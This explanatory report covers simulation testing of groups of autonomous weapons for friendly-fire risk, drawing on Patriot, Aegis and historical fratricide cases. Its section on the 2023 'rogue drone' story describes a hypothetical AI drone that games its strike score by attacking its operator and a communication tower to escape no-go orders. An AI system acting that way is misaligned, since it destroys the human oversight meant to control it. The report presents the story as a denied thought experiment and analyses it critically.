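# Testing groups of autonomous military systems in simulation before deployment, and the risk of friendly fire

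## What is being tested, and what a military simulation contains

Armed forces plan to use automated weapons, drones and battle-management software side by side. Before deployment, they can run these systems together in simulation, under the orders and airspace arrangements that would apply in war, to see whether the systems attack, block or provoke one another. The most serious of these outcomes is fratricide, or friendly fire, in which a force attacks its own or allied people or equipment, either believing they are hostile or not knowing they are there. An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out some of its actions without further human commands. The term covers both a drone that finds its own way round a hill and a missile battery that picks its own targets.

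Friendly fire is much older than autonomy, but automation has already contributed to it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes both losses to a mix of human and machine failures. The newer worry is that several such machines could meet with no person able to sort out the confusion.

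CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), written by Josh Wallin, a fellow in the think tank's defence programme, opens with a fictional case set in eastern Europe in 2035. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike. They come from different manufacturers because those were the two at hand. As they close in, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, while the other classifies it, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting a human, and there is no time to fly back to where a message would get through, because their batteries are running down and the vehicle is about to move. Wallin offers several ways to break the tie (trust the surveillance drone's first report, treat any doubt as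 a veto, or let each munition follow its own logic) without claiming that any is right.

Both munitions may have passed every test that their makers set, but those tests do not show how often the pair would attack a friendly vehicle. Suppose, for illustration, that each munition, tested alone, mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 5 per cent of the time and correctly recognises an enemy vehicle 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If each acts on its own judgement, the probability that at least one attacks a friendly vehicle is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If both must agree before a strike, the probability falls to 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, but the pair then attacks an enemy vehicle only 64 per cent of the time (0.8²), compared with 96 per cent when each acts alone. The risk to the friendly crew is 39 times as high when each acts alone, although each munition's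 test report would be the same under both arrangements.

The 0.25 per cent figure holds only if the two munitions fail independently. If both makers bought the same image classifier, a camouflage net that fools one munition will probably fool the other, and the figure rises back towards 5 per cent. A fault that makes many units fail together, such as a flaw in a shared classifier or a lost data link, is a common-cause error. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes a case from crewed aviation. In February 2007 six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, apparently because some part of the code could not handle the jump in time. The pilots lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications. Flying as a group gave them no protection against the fault because all six aircraft ran the same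 code.

People in Wallin's situation would also disagree, but CNAS (2025) noted when announcing the report that crews can fall back on intuition, training and informal communication, whereas engineers have to program coordination into autonomous systems in advance, even when different vendors build them. Wallin points out that working radios would not be enough, because two systems could share their target classifications and still have no way to agree on what to do. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines pass data to one another. He wants the Defense Department to explore behavioural standards as well, which would fix how systems manoeuvre and fire around each other, like the procedures that human operators learn. He also wants testers to share simulation tools across programmes, because he thinks engineers who develop against the same simulated neighbours will tend to build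 compatible systems even if they never meet. CNAS bases this case on a scenario and on examples from the US military, which give good reason to think that such failures can happen, but it does not estimate how often they would.

### Why the testing moves into simulation

Wallin expects future forces to contain hundreds or perhaps thousands of autonomous systems. A force of *n* units contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two units make one pair, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Many of those pairs are alike, so a tester can reasonably count types of system instead of individual machines. Ten types still make 55 pairings, including each type paired with itself, and each pairing may behave differently under different orders, weather and jamming.

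Problems can also spread beyond a pair of systems. The US National Academies, in a 2023 report on testing AI-enabled systems, want tests to account for effects that cascade across weapons, command arrangements and computer networks. Some of these effects would pass through software at the command post. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from another Washington think tank, describes a layer of software above the drones that fuses intelligence feeds, assigns tasks, prevents aircraft from colliding and tracks where each drone is and whose it is. One wrong entry in that layer can mislead every drone that relies on it, so tests should include it.

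The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws the boundary a little differently. It covers machines that act physically and team with other systems, but excludes decision aids that do not physically act. A program that only recommends targets to an officer would seem to be excluded, although its errors could start the chain of events that a group test is looking for. The guidebook stresses the need for simulation. The central difficulty it identifies is that no human operator is in continuous control, so the machine has to observe, interpret, decide and act by itself across a wide range of conditions, and "black box" components may perform in unknown ways in any untested scenario. The Department of Defense office responsible for developmental testing calls comprehensive testing of AI-enabled systems unrealistic and intends to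 rely more on modelling and simulation.

### What goes into the model

A military simulation must include a force's orders as well as its machines. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and what identification it needs first. An airspace plan sets the corridors, altitude blocks, closed zones and times that keep friendly aircraft, missiles and artillery apart. Officers write both for other officers, so somebody has to translate them into code. A trained person can interpret an order to fire only on aircraft that show hostile intent, but software needs a condition it can compute, perhaps based on speed, heading and distance from the defended site. A simulation can expose a poor translation, provided it uses the same translation as the fielded system.

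Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. For aircraft, it relies heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query and reply. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an outdated code, or jamming may have blocked the reply. Much of the discussion in later sections concerns how people and machines interpret a missing reply.

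Military analysts classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real or simulated. A live simulation puts real people in real equipment, as in a field exercise. A virtual one puts real people in simulators, and a constructive one has simulated people in simulated equipment. Engineers can link the three, so that a real aircraft over a test range, a pilot in a simulator and a hundred simulated drones all appear in one battle. Autonomous systems fit these categories a little awkwardly, since the "person" is itself software. The more demanding way to simulate a drone is to run its actual code on simulated sensor readings. A less demanding way is to replace that code with a simplified stand-in. Tests with the stand-in may well reveal a clash between two sets of rules, because it contains the rules, but they cannot reveal a bug in the code it replaces.

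Constructive models also differ in what they compute. In an agent-based model, each unit senses, decides and acts by its own rules, and the group's result follows from what the units do. An aggregate, or coarse-grained, model tracks whole forces using averages such as loss rates and does not represent individual encounters.

A model's resolution is how finely it divides what it represents, for example into battalions, vehicles or single sensor readings. Its fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches the real thing in the respects that matter to the question being studied. Suppose a model updates the position of every aircraft a hundred times a second and gives every friendly aircraft an IFF transponder that always works. It has very high resolution but is nearly worthless for studying mistaken identity. A model that moves aircraft as dots every ten seconds, but loses IFF replies as often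 as the real equipment does, has far lower resolution and more fidelity for this purpose. How much resolution a friendly-fire study needs is harder to determine and depends on which mechanism the analyst is studying. At any resolution, the model should go through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). Verification checks that the programmers built the model as specified, validation checks that it matches reality well enough for a stated use, and accreditation is an authority's acceptance of it for that use.

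### One encounter, step by step

In an invented example of how these parts work together, the surveillance drone from Wallin's scenario flies home under the same jamming, past an automated air-defence battery on its own side.

The analysts begin with the scenario, which sets the terrain, the weather, the range of the enemy's jammers, and the position, fuel, weapons and software of every unit. It also includes the airspace plan and the battery's rules of engagement. The plan here gives returning drones a corridor 2 kilometres wide, open from 14:00 to 14:30. Under the rules, the battery fires on an aircraft that two separate indications mark as hostile once it comes within 15 kilometres of the bridge the battery guards, unless the command software reports it as friendly within 20 seconds.

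Once the simulation starts, it calculates a new position for each unit at every step, for example every second. Jamming has cut off the drone's satellite navigation, so the drone estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows. By 14:10 it is 3 kilometres from the centre line and 2 kilometres outside the corridor, but its software still places it in the middle. The simulation has to store both the true and the estimated position. A model that stored only the true position and let the drone steer by it would unintentionally remove this source of friendly fire.

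The program next simulates detection. At each sweep of the battery's radar, it calculates the chance that the radar picks up the drone, given the distance, the drone's size and the ground in between, and compares that chance with a random number to decide whether it does. A single detection gives only an object's approximate range and bearing. Track formation joins successive detections into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and course. This step can also introduce errors. When a friendly and an enemy aircraft cross, the software may swap their tracks and attach the "friendly" label to the enemy.

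In this run the track is accurate, and the battery sends an IFF query to identify the aircraft. The drone's transponder replies correctly, but the jamming blocks the reply. Because the identification software receives no reply and the aircraft is outside any corridor, it labels the track hostile.

At the ROE check that follows, there are two indications and the drone is 14 kilometres from the bridge, so the conditions for firing are met. But the same jamming campaign produced both indications, by pushing the drone out of the corridor and silencing the IFF reply. The rule was presumably meant to require two independent grounds for firing, but under jamming the two indications amount to only one.

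The airspace check compares the track with the plan to see whether any friendly aircraft should be at that place and time, and whether the battery's interceptor missile would cross a corridor in use. The plan shows no friendly aircraft there, and the interceptor's path is clear. The battery's last check is to query the command software, which holds the drone's flight plan and could correct the mistake. Without jamming, the answer takes five seconds. Under jamming, the message needs several attempts and the answer takes 26 seconds, but the battery fires at 20.

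The simulation computes the interceptor's flight, then draws one random number to determine whether it hits and another to determine how much damage it does. The drone is lost, and the program logs the whole sequence.

No single component was clearly at fault. The transponder replied, the radar track was accurate, the battery obeyed its ROE, and the command software gave the right answer six seconds late. A test of the battery alone, against a scripted target that strays from the corridor and gives no IFF reply, would have scored the engagement as a success. The repair is not obvious either. Raising the limit from 20 seconds to 30 would save the drone, but it would also let an enemy missile flying at 300 metres a second come 3 kilometres closer to the bridge.

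### What the log has to hold

The log's most basic entry is who fired on whom. To be useful, the entry also needs the target's true identity, the label the shooter gave it, and the evidence for that label. After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct what a crew saw and believed. In a simulation, both the true situation and each unit's picture of it are available at every step, which may be the method's greatest practical advantage.

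Analysts run the same scenario many times with fresh random numbers. In some runs the command software's answer will arrive after 18 seconds and the drone will fly home unharmed. A bare count of losses would treat such a run as uneventful. A log that records near misses would show that a friendly aircraft carried a hostile label, passed the ROE check and came within two seconds of being fired on. Near misses of this sort will often outnumber losses, and they point to the same mechanism, so they are worth defining before the runs begin. (Two friendly aircraft passing too close together can count as another sort.)

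The log must also record missions that friendly systems blocked or abandoned. If Wallin's two munitions circle over the trees until their batteries run out, they hurt no friendly soldiers, but if the vehicle was a tank, it drives away. A designer can reduce the friendly-fire count to zero by making every system too cautious to do its job, and only a record of failed missions would reveal this.

The hardest entries to get right are those that record what provoked each shot. For example, an armed drone from a third manufacturer might detect the battery's launch, find no friendly battery at that spot on its map, treat the launch as a hostile act and attack. The log would then contain two friendly-fire incidents, and an analyst who counted them separately would miss that one caused the other. Each shot therefore needs a link to whatever provoked it, including enemy actions, because a decoy or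 jammer that never hits anything can still lead one friendly unit to fire on another.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

Public confusion over a story told in 2023 shows why it matters whether such a log exists. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. The society's account, reproduced in Willison (2023), presented it as "one simulated test". In the story, a drone was sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Because training had rewarded destroying sites, the AI came to treat a no-go as an obstacle and attacked the operator. In a later part of the story, which Gizmodo quoted, the drone learned that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower instead.

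The Guardian reported this on 1 June 2023 as something that had happened in a simulation, and news outlets around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied it the next day. In *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, Losey and Demarest (2023) quoted Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." The Royal Aeronautical Society added that Hamilton had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. Wood reports that Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

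He was partly right. It is clear without a simulation that a scoring scheme that awards points only for destroying missile sites gives a drone no reason to spare an operator who forbids a strike. Whether training would produce the attack depends on whether the simulated drone can fire on the operator, whether it does so during training, and how that affects its score. A simulation would have had to settle each of these questions, and the drone might not have attacked. In the thought experiment, the author chose the ending. There was no scenario to inspect, number of runs or log, so we can't tell from the story how likely the behaviour is. Even a true account would have revealed little about groups of systems, because it concerned one drone and its operator. Wallin's story about two munitions, which he openly says is fictional, is no better as evidence. Either story would be a reasonable scenario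 to simulate.

Wood also argues that if the Air Force really had found a drone attacking its operator in simulation, the test would have served its purpose, and the proper response would have been to fix the fault, or to drop the project if nobody could fix it or adequately reduce the risk. If every bad result brings calls to halt development, developers will disclose fewer mistakes without making fewer. Friendly-fire simulations are especially vulnerable to this because a team can get a clean result so easily. If the team assumes that every friendly transponder works and every message arrives on time, the battery in the example above will never shoot down the drone, no matter how many thousands of times they run the simulation.

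## What accident investigations found that earlier testing had missed

Accident investigations show which conditions combined before a friendly weapon fired, so they are a good guide to what a simulation has to include. The best-documented cases with a highly automated weapon involve the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and a US fighter attacked another Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed all three incidents and published a short summary, but the full report is classified. The Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, and some of what happened is still disputed.

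A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. In this war it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A crew following its orders would therefore fire on an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile, which happened twice.

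Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system built to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes of identity are far more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Units used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because people cannot manage each step of a ballistic-missile engagement in the time available, and the apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

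### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. It was still 23:48 on 22 March by the clock the RAF used, so sources give both dates.

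Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado jet descending towards Ali Al Salem met them. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

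Coalition forces used two IFF modes, an unencrypted Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used and an encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a ground check before engine start, but RAF investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They thought a power-supply failure was the most likely explanation, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. Crews had procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it was broken.

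The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the decision, but a relayed voice call would probably have been too slow for either. The RAF investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

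US Central Command's explanation was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes. They also blamed the routing. The Tornado had flown at the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but that procedure did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

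A fairly coarse simulation could have exposed this fault. It needed the return procedure, the positions of the batteries, the real classification criteria and one aircraft whose transponder had failed without its crew knowing, but not a detailed model of the jet or even the radar. It would also have had to represent the battery without its data link or Mode 1 codes. Testers could reasonably have assumed this condition, since commanders had let the battery operate without that equipment so that it could protect nearby troops. A tester who assumed a fully equipped battery would have given the simulated crew two more chances to identify the Tornado than the real crew had. A constructive simulation would not have revealed how far the crew trusted the computer unless someone had first measured that trust in real crews.

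In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems*, an MIT master's thesis, McCarthy (2013) analyzes the same accident using a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. The method treats an accident as a failure of control, which need not start with a broken part. Each controller of a process, whether a general, a gunner or a computer, works from a model of it, and accidents mostly happen when the model no longer matches the process. The Tornado's crew believed that their IFF worked. The air wing believed that a ground check was enough and that somebody would report any fault in flight. The battery's crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that Mode 4 would have identified a friendly aircraft.

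McCarthy examined seven parts of the command structure, from the battery and the aircraft up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. He found that battalion headquarters had let the battery operate with only one means of identifying aircraft, and that the land and air commands had failed to coordinate their airspace despite having liaison officers with each other. He also wanted aircraft IFF codes checked against an independent source, because a ground crew that checks them against the codes it has just loaded can confirm that the equipment works but not that it loaded the right set. He worked from the public summaries, had no new evidence, and had to guess at some of the reasoning inside the headquarters. His analysis is still a good guide to how much of a force a simulation should include, because simulating only the battery and the aircraft would omit five of the seven parts he examined.

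### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On the next incident, the Board states only that a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot believed was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had been tracking the aircraft by mistake. The other details come from StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a brief, unsourced item that deserves some caution. By this account, an F-16 pilot hunting Iraqi air defences on 24 March noticed a ground radar tracking the aircraft and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the Patriot's radar. The battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system in automatic mode. The system did not fire back, apparently because it had picked up the F-16's IFF signal.

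If that is right, IFF worked but did not prevent the attack. The battery could query the aircraft, but the pilot had no way to query a radar on the ground. The battery would have passed a test on its own, since it identified a friendly aircraft and held its fire. To expose the fault, a simulation would have to model the radar's emissions reaching the aircraft, the warning to the pilot and the pilot's response. It would also have to model what the pilot knew about friendly positions, because the human part of the failure was that the pilot mistook a friendly battery for an Iraqi one.

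After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Shortly after midnight on 2 April, a ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what followed, largely from unnamed sources. Its author was a Texas television reporter whose team had been embedded with the battalion until shortly before the incident. Several batteries seemed to be tracking the object, which was predicted to hit one of them, Echo Battery. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order amounted to an order to fire. A missile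 launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military investigation, released after more than 20 months, traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. It remains unclear what the track was. Riggs's sources said that the jet itself showed up as a missile. Hawley wrote much the same in 2007, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created the track and there was no object behind it. In this account, the Patriot missile arrived where a ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never have a firm answer.

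If the computer misread a real aircraft, a tester could try to reproduce the fault by flying a simulated F/A-18 past the classification software. If the track was false, the simulation needs radars that suffer interference and a missile seeker that can pick up the wrong target. In that case, the agreement among the batteries may also have been much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled all of them, which would be another common-cause error.

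Finding the launcher problem required far less detail. Two launcher states, two engagement modes and the presence or absence of a hostile track give eight combinations, and in one of them the system fires without anyone deciding that it should. A tester could have found this by listing the combinations on paper. But the list would not have shown that an officer who thought a missile was seconds away would lose track of which mode his batteries were in. Measuring how often that happens requires putting real people in a simulator under similar pressure.

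Riggs also heard that officers at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for White's flight leader change from unknown to ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but their battery was further to the rear, so they had time to examine the flight data, and they held their fire. The system could show whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but Echo's missiles had left before anyone there could check. The comparison rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, White's flight leader survived and White did not because the second battery had a few more seconds, so a simulation should vary the distance between the battery and the supposed threat.

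In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, argued that the Army should have stood the system down until it understood the shootings. Doing so could have let missiles through. The Board credits Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. After White's death, the Air Force took the lesser step of barring the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive faster than approval can. Patriot did not fire again, and luckily there were no more Iraqi missiles to stop. A simulation that measured only friendly losses would have given the new rule a perfect score, without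 accounting for its effect on missile defence.

### What the testers already knew

Earlier testing had already revealed some of the problems behind these accidents. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Patriot's tests from 1994 to 2001 as an assistant secretary of defense, told CBS News that the system kept targeting friendly aircraft on the test range. The tests used real pilots and soldiers but no real missiles, and he said that with real missiles they would have shot down friendly aircraft. A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and the military later confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. The Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and remained puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix.

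More warnings came just before the invasion. Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait react to false missile tracks, and once a contractor's employee threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled at them not to shoot. Soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document, which the Army posted online by mistake, recorded that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war and that nobody had told units in Kuwait. The contractor's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for training. A simulation could still have shown crews artificial ones to test how they responded, but without knowing the cause, its builders could not have predicted where or when the real ones would appear.

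Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the human causes, describes why so little came of the test results. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Everyone assumed that the operators would make up for the errors, and no test checked whether they could. This assumption is probably the most important thing that testing missed, and simulator trials with crews could have tested it.

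In 2006 the Army tested a new version of the software, developed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Fratricides similar to those of 2003 were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent during the test itself", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The crews had not learned the new system well enough, so the planners rewrote test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The US Government Accountability Office calls the result of such practices a hollow test, one that meets the requirement to test but teaches little about the system. Hawley adds that a programme manager must respond to a hardware fault with a repair plan, but the independent evaluator could not require the Army's training commands to respond to a training fault. By 2017, similar incidents were still occurring in tests of software upgrades, particularly when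 events departed from the script.

The Tornado's crew died in 2003 because a computer mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Eleven years later, in its report for fiscal year 2014, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, was still recommending a Patriot flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate the models and simulations.

### Why an ordinary test would probably show nothing

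The Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the war, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at about 4,000 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot fatally misclassified one friendly sortie in 20,000. The expected number of errors over the whole war would be 41,000/20,000, or about 2, which matches what happened. If testers had flown 200 friendly sorties past a battery before the war, the probability of seeing at least one such error would have been 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent.

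Nobody knows the real rate. Some sorties passed no Patriot, others must have passed several, and the Board thought that batteries could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times. Misclassifications were also more common than shootdowns, if Riggs's account of the near misses is right. The example shows only that a fault can be too rare to show up in a test of reasonable size and still be likely to kill someone in a war.

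The proportion of friendly aircraft matters as much as the error rate. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. In a test with 100 enemy missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, the same illustrative error rate of one in 20,000 would give an expected 0.005 shots at friendly aircraft. If the battery fired at every missile, about one shot in 20,000 would be at a friendly aircraft. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in Iraq it had thousands of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile for every real missile. The Board similarly criticised Patriot's design because its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, while the war brought few missiles and an enormous number of friendly aircraft. A simulation with many enemies and only a handful of friends would repeat that error.

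An average rate also doesn't show which conditions are dangerous. Suppose that one sortie in 1,000 returns with a failed transponder, and that one in 20 of those descends towards a battery along a path that looks like a missile's. Both conditions then occur together once in 20,000 sorties. If the battery always fires in that situation, a tester who deliberately sets it up will see the fault in the first run. Coyle's tests may have found friendly-fire problems so readily because the range presented crews with harder cases than a typical sortie would.

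### The USS *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

The Navy's main air-defence system, Aegis, links a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* was escorting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornets. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a second missile passed close enough to another Super Hornet to shake it. That aircraft's crew saw the missile fall into the sea, and later landed. The ships had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier. Hours before the shootdown, the group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

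The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Ships in a carrier group share their radar tracks over data links, so that each can see what the others detect. *Gettysburg* had lost some of these links, and its IFF information did not match the shared tracks. Its crew mistook jets returning to the carrier for incoming cruise missiles. The investigators also found that the ships and aircraft had not trained together enough. The Navy has since made repairs to the equipment.

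As in the Tornado case, friendly aircraft were returning from a strike towards a unit that expected missiles from the same general direction, and IFF failed to tell the two apart. A simulation of the group could have exposed the danger if it had combined a missile attack with the jets' return and interrupted the data links during both. It would also have had to give each ship its own, possibly wrong, picture of the sky. A model that gave every ship the same perfect picture, as a coarse model easily might, could not have reproduced the fault. The lack of training together is harder to simulate. Testers would need the actual crews at their consoles before they had learned to work as a team, because the group had not yet done so in the Red Sea.

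The comparison with Patriot also helps show how much automation is to blame. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Aegis is more adjustable, since a crew can set rules in advance for which kinds of track the system may engage by itself. More people also work on its air picture. After 2003, the Army tried out a new coordination centre for Patriot battalions, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van were enough. *Gettysburg* had such a centre, and officers there made the decision to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. Another Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Hawley complains that the people who assessed Patriot's human factors never mentioned the case in their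 documents.

More people and adjustable automation are probably still improvements, but they help only if somebody in the room has information that contradicts the wrong label. On *Gettysburg*, the faults had damaged the information the crew relied on. A simulation that compares "human in control" with "automatic" would miss this problem unless it also varied what the human could see.

### Kuwait, and what investigations cannot show

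Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences, while press reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired. The two accounts may not conflict, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences. But testers would need to simulate a pilot and a missile battery quite differently, because the two use different sensors, get different warning times and may work under different rules of engagement. Until investigators publish findings that establish who fired and why, testers can learn little from the case except that an allied force may make the mistake.

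Accident investigations follow losses, so they do not cover accidents that testing prevented. If a test in the 1990s led engineers to correct a fault that would have brought down a third jet in 2003, there was no crash to investigate. The battery that held its fire on 2 April is in the public record because a journalist had sources in the battalion. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often testing works, or to conclude that most warnings go unheeded, even though tests had given warning of the Patriot faults.

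Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a decision. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in White's case for not aborting the missile after launch, reasoning that the evidence available at the time was sufficient. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A simulation could help settle such a dispute, since testers could give fifty other officers the same screens and the same few seconds and count how many stopped the missile.

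## Historical friendly-fire records and models of the identification decision

Investigations explain a few accidents in detail, but they do not show how common each cause is or how often friendly fire happens in ordinary fighting. A simulation needs estimates of both. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) reports that friendly fire caused nearly 80 per cent of British combat losses in the 1991 Gulf War. The British Ministry of Defence faced this lack of estimates after the war, when it wanted to know which of three remedies gave the best value: giving troops more information about where everyone was, fitting identification devices, or improving training and procedures.

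Scientists at what is now the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) first tried to study fratricide by including it in simulated battles. *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts* (Syms, 2008) describes these attempts as largely unsuccessful. Mistaken identity depends on briefings, expectation, stress and fatigue as well as terrain and sensors, and the modellers had little data on any of these. In 1996 Di Wardleworth proposed listing past incidents and their causes, both to improve understanding of fratricide and to provide data for the simulations.

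### The catalogue

The list began as an unofficial project, and people inside and outside the laboratory sent in cases. The first working paper, in 2004, listed 1,318 incidents from more than 300 sources, and by 2008 the catalogue held about 2,600. A general book of military history typically yielded two to six incidents. Official records were a surprisingly poor source. Officers who keep war diaries avoid guessing at uncertain causes, medical staff treat wounds without asking who inflicted them, and the electronic records of one deployment run to several terabytes, too much to search in practice. A usable account often appears only years later, after an inquiry reports or someone publishes a memoir.

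Each record includes where and when the incident happened, who attacked whom, the losses, which of nine categories of cause applied, and whether the victims fired back. Syms says they often did, which is a good reason to let simulated victims fire back too.

Half of the twentieth-century incidents took place between land forces, and another 19 per cent were air attacks on land forces. Because 32 per cent crossed from one environment to another, such as from air to land, a simulation confined to one service's equipment would leave out about a third of the recorded incidents. Failure to recognise the target's physical features contributed to 40 per cent of incidents and command-and-control errors to 37 per cent, often in the same incident. Typically, someone did not receive information about friendly units and then misidentified what he saw.

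The catalogue gives an average of about 1.5 causes per incident, which Syms considers far too low. British researchers examined ten incidents from 1991 to 2003 in detail, mainly using inquiry reports, and recorded 200 contributing factors, or 20 per incident. Failures of communication or information were the most common, with 42, while equipment and technology accounted for only 5. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the factors by judgement. Even so, a simulation with a detailed sensor and no message traffic would probably omit the most common type of factor while modelling a much rarer one closely.

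To compare wars of different sizes, Dstl divided the number of incidents, including near misses, by the number of unit-days. One unit-day is one battalion-sized unit in the field for one day.

| Operation | Incidents per unit-day | UK incidents | Unit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
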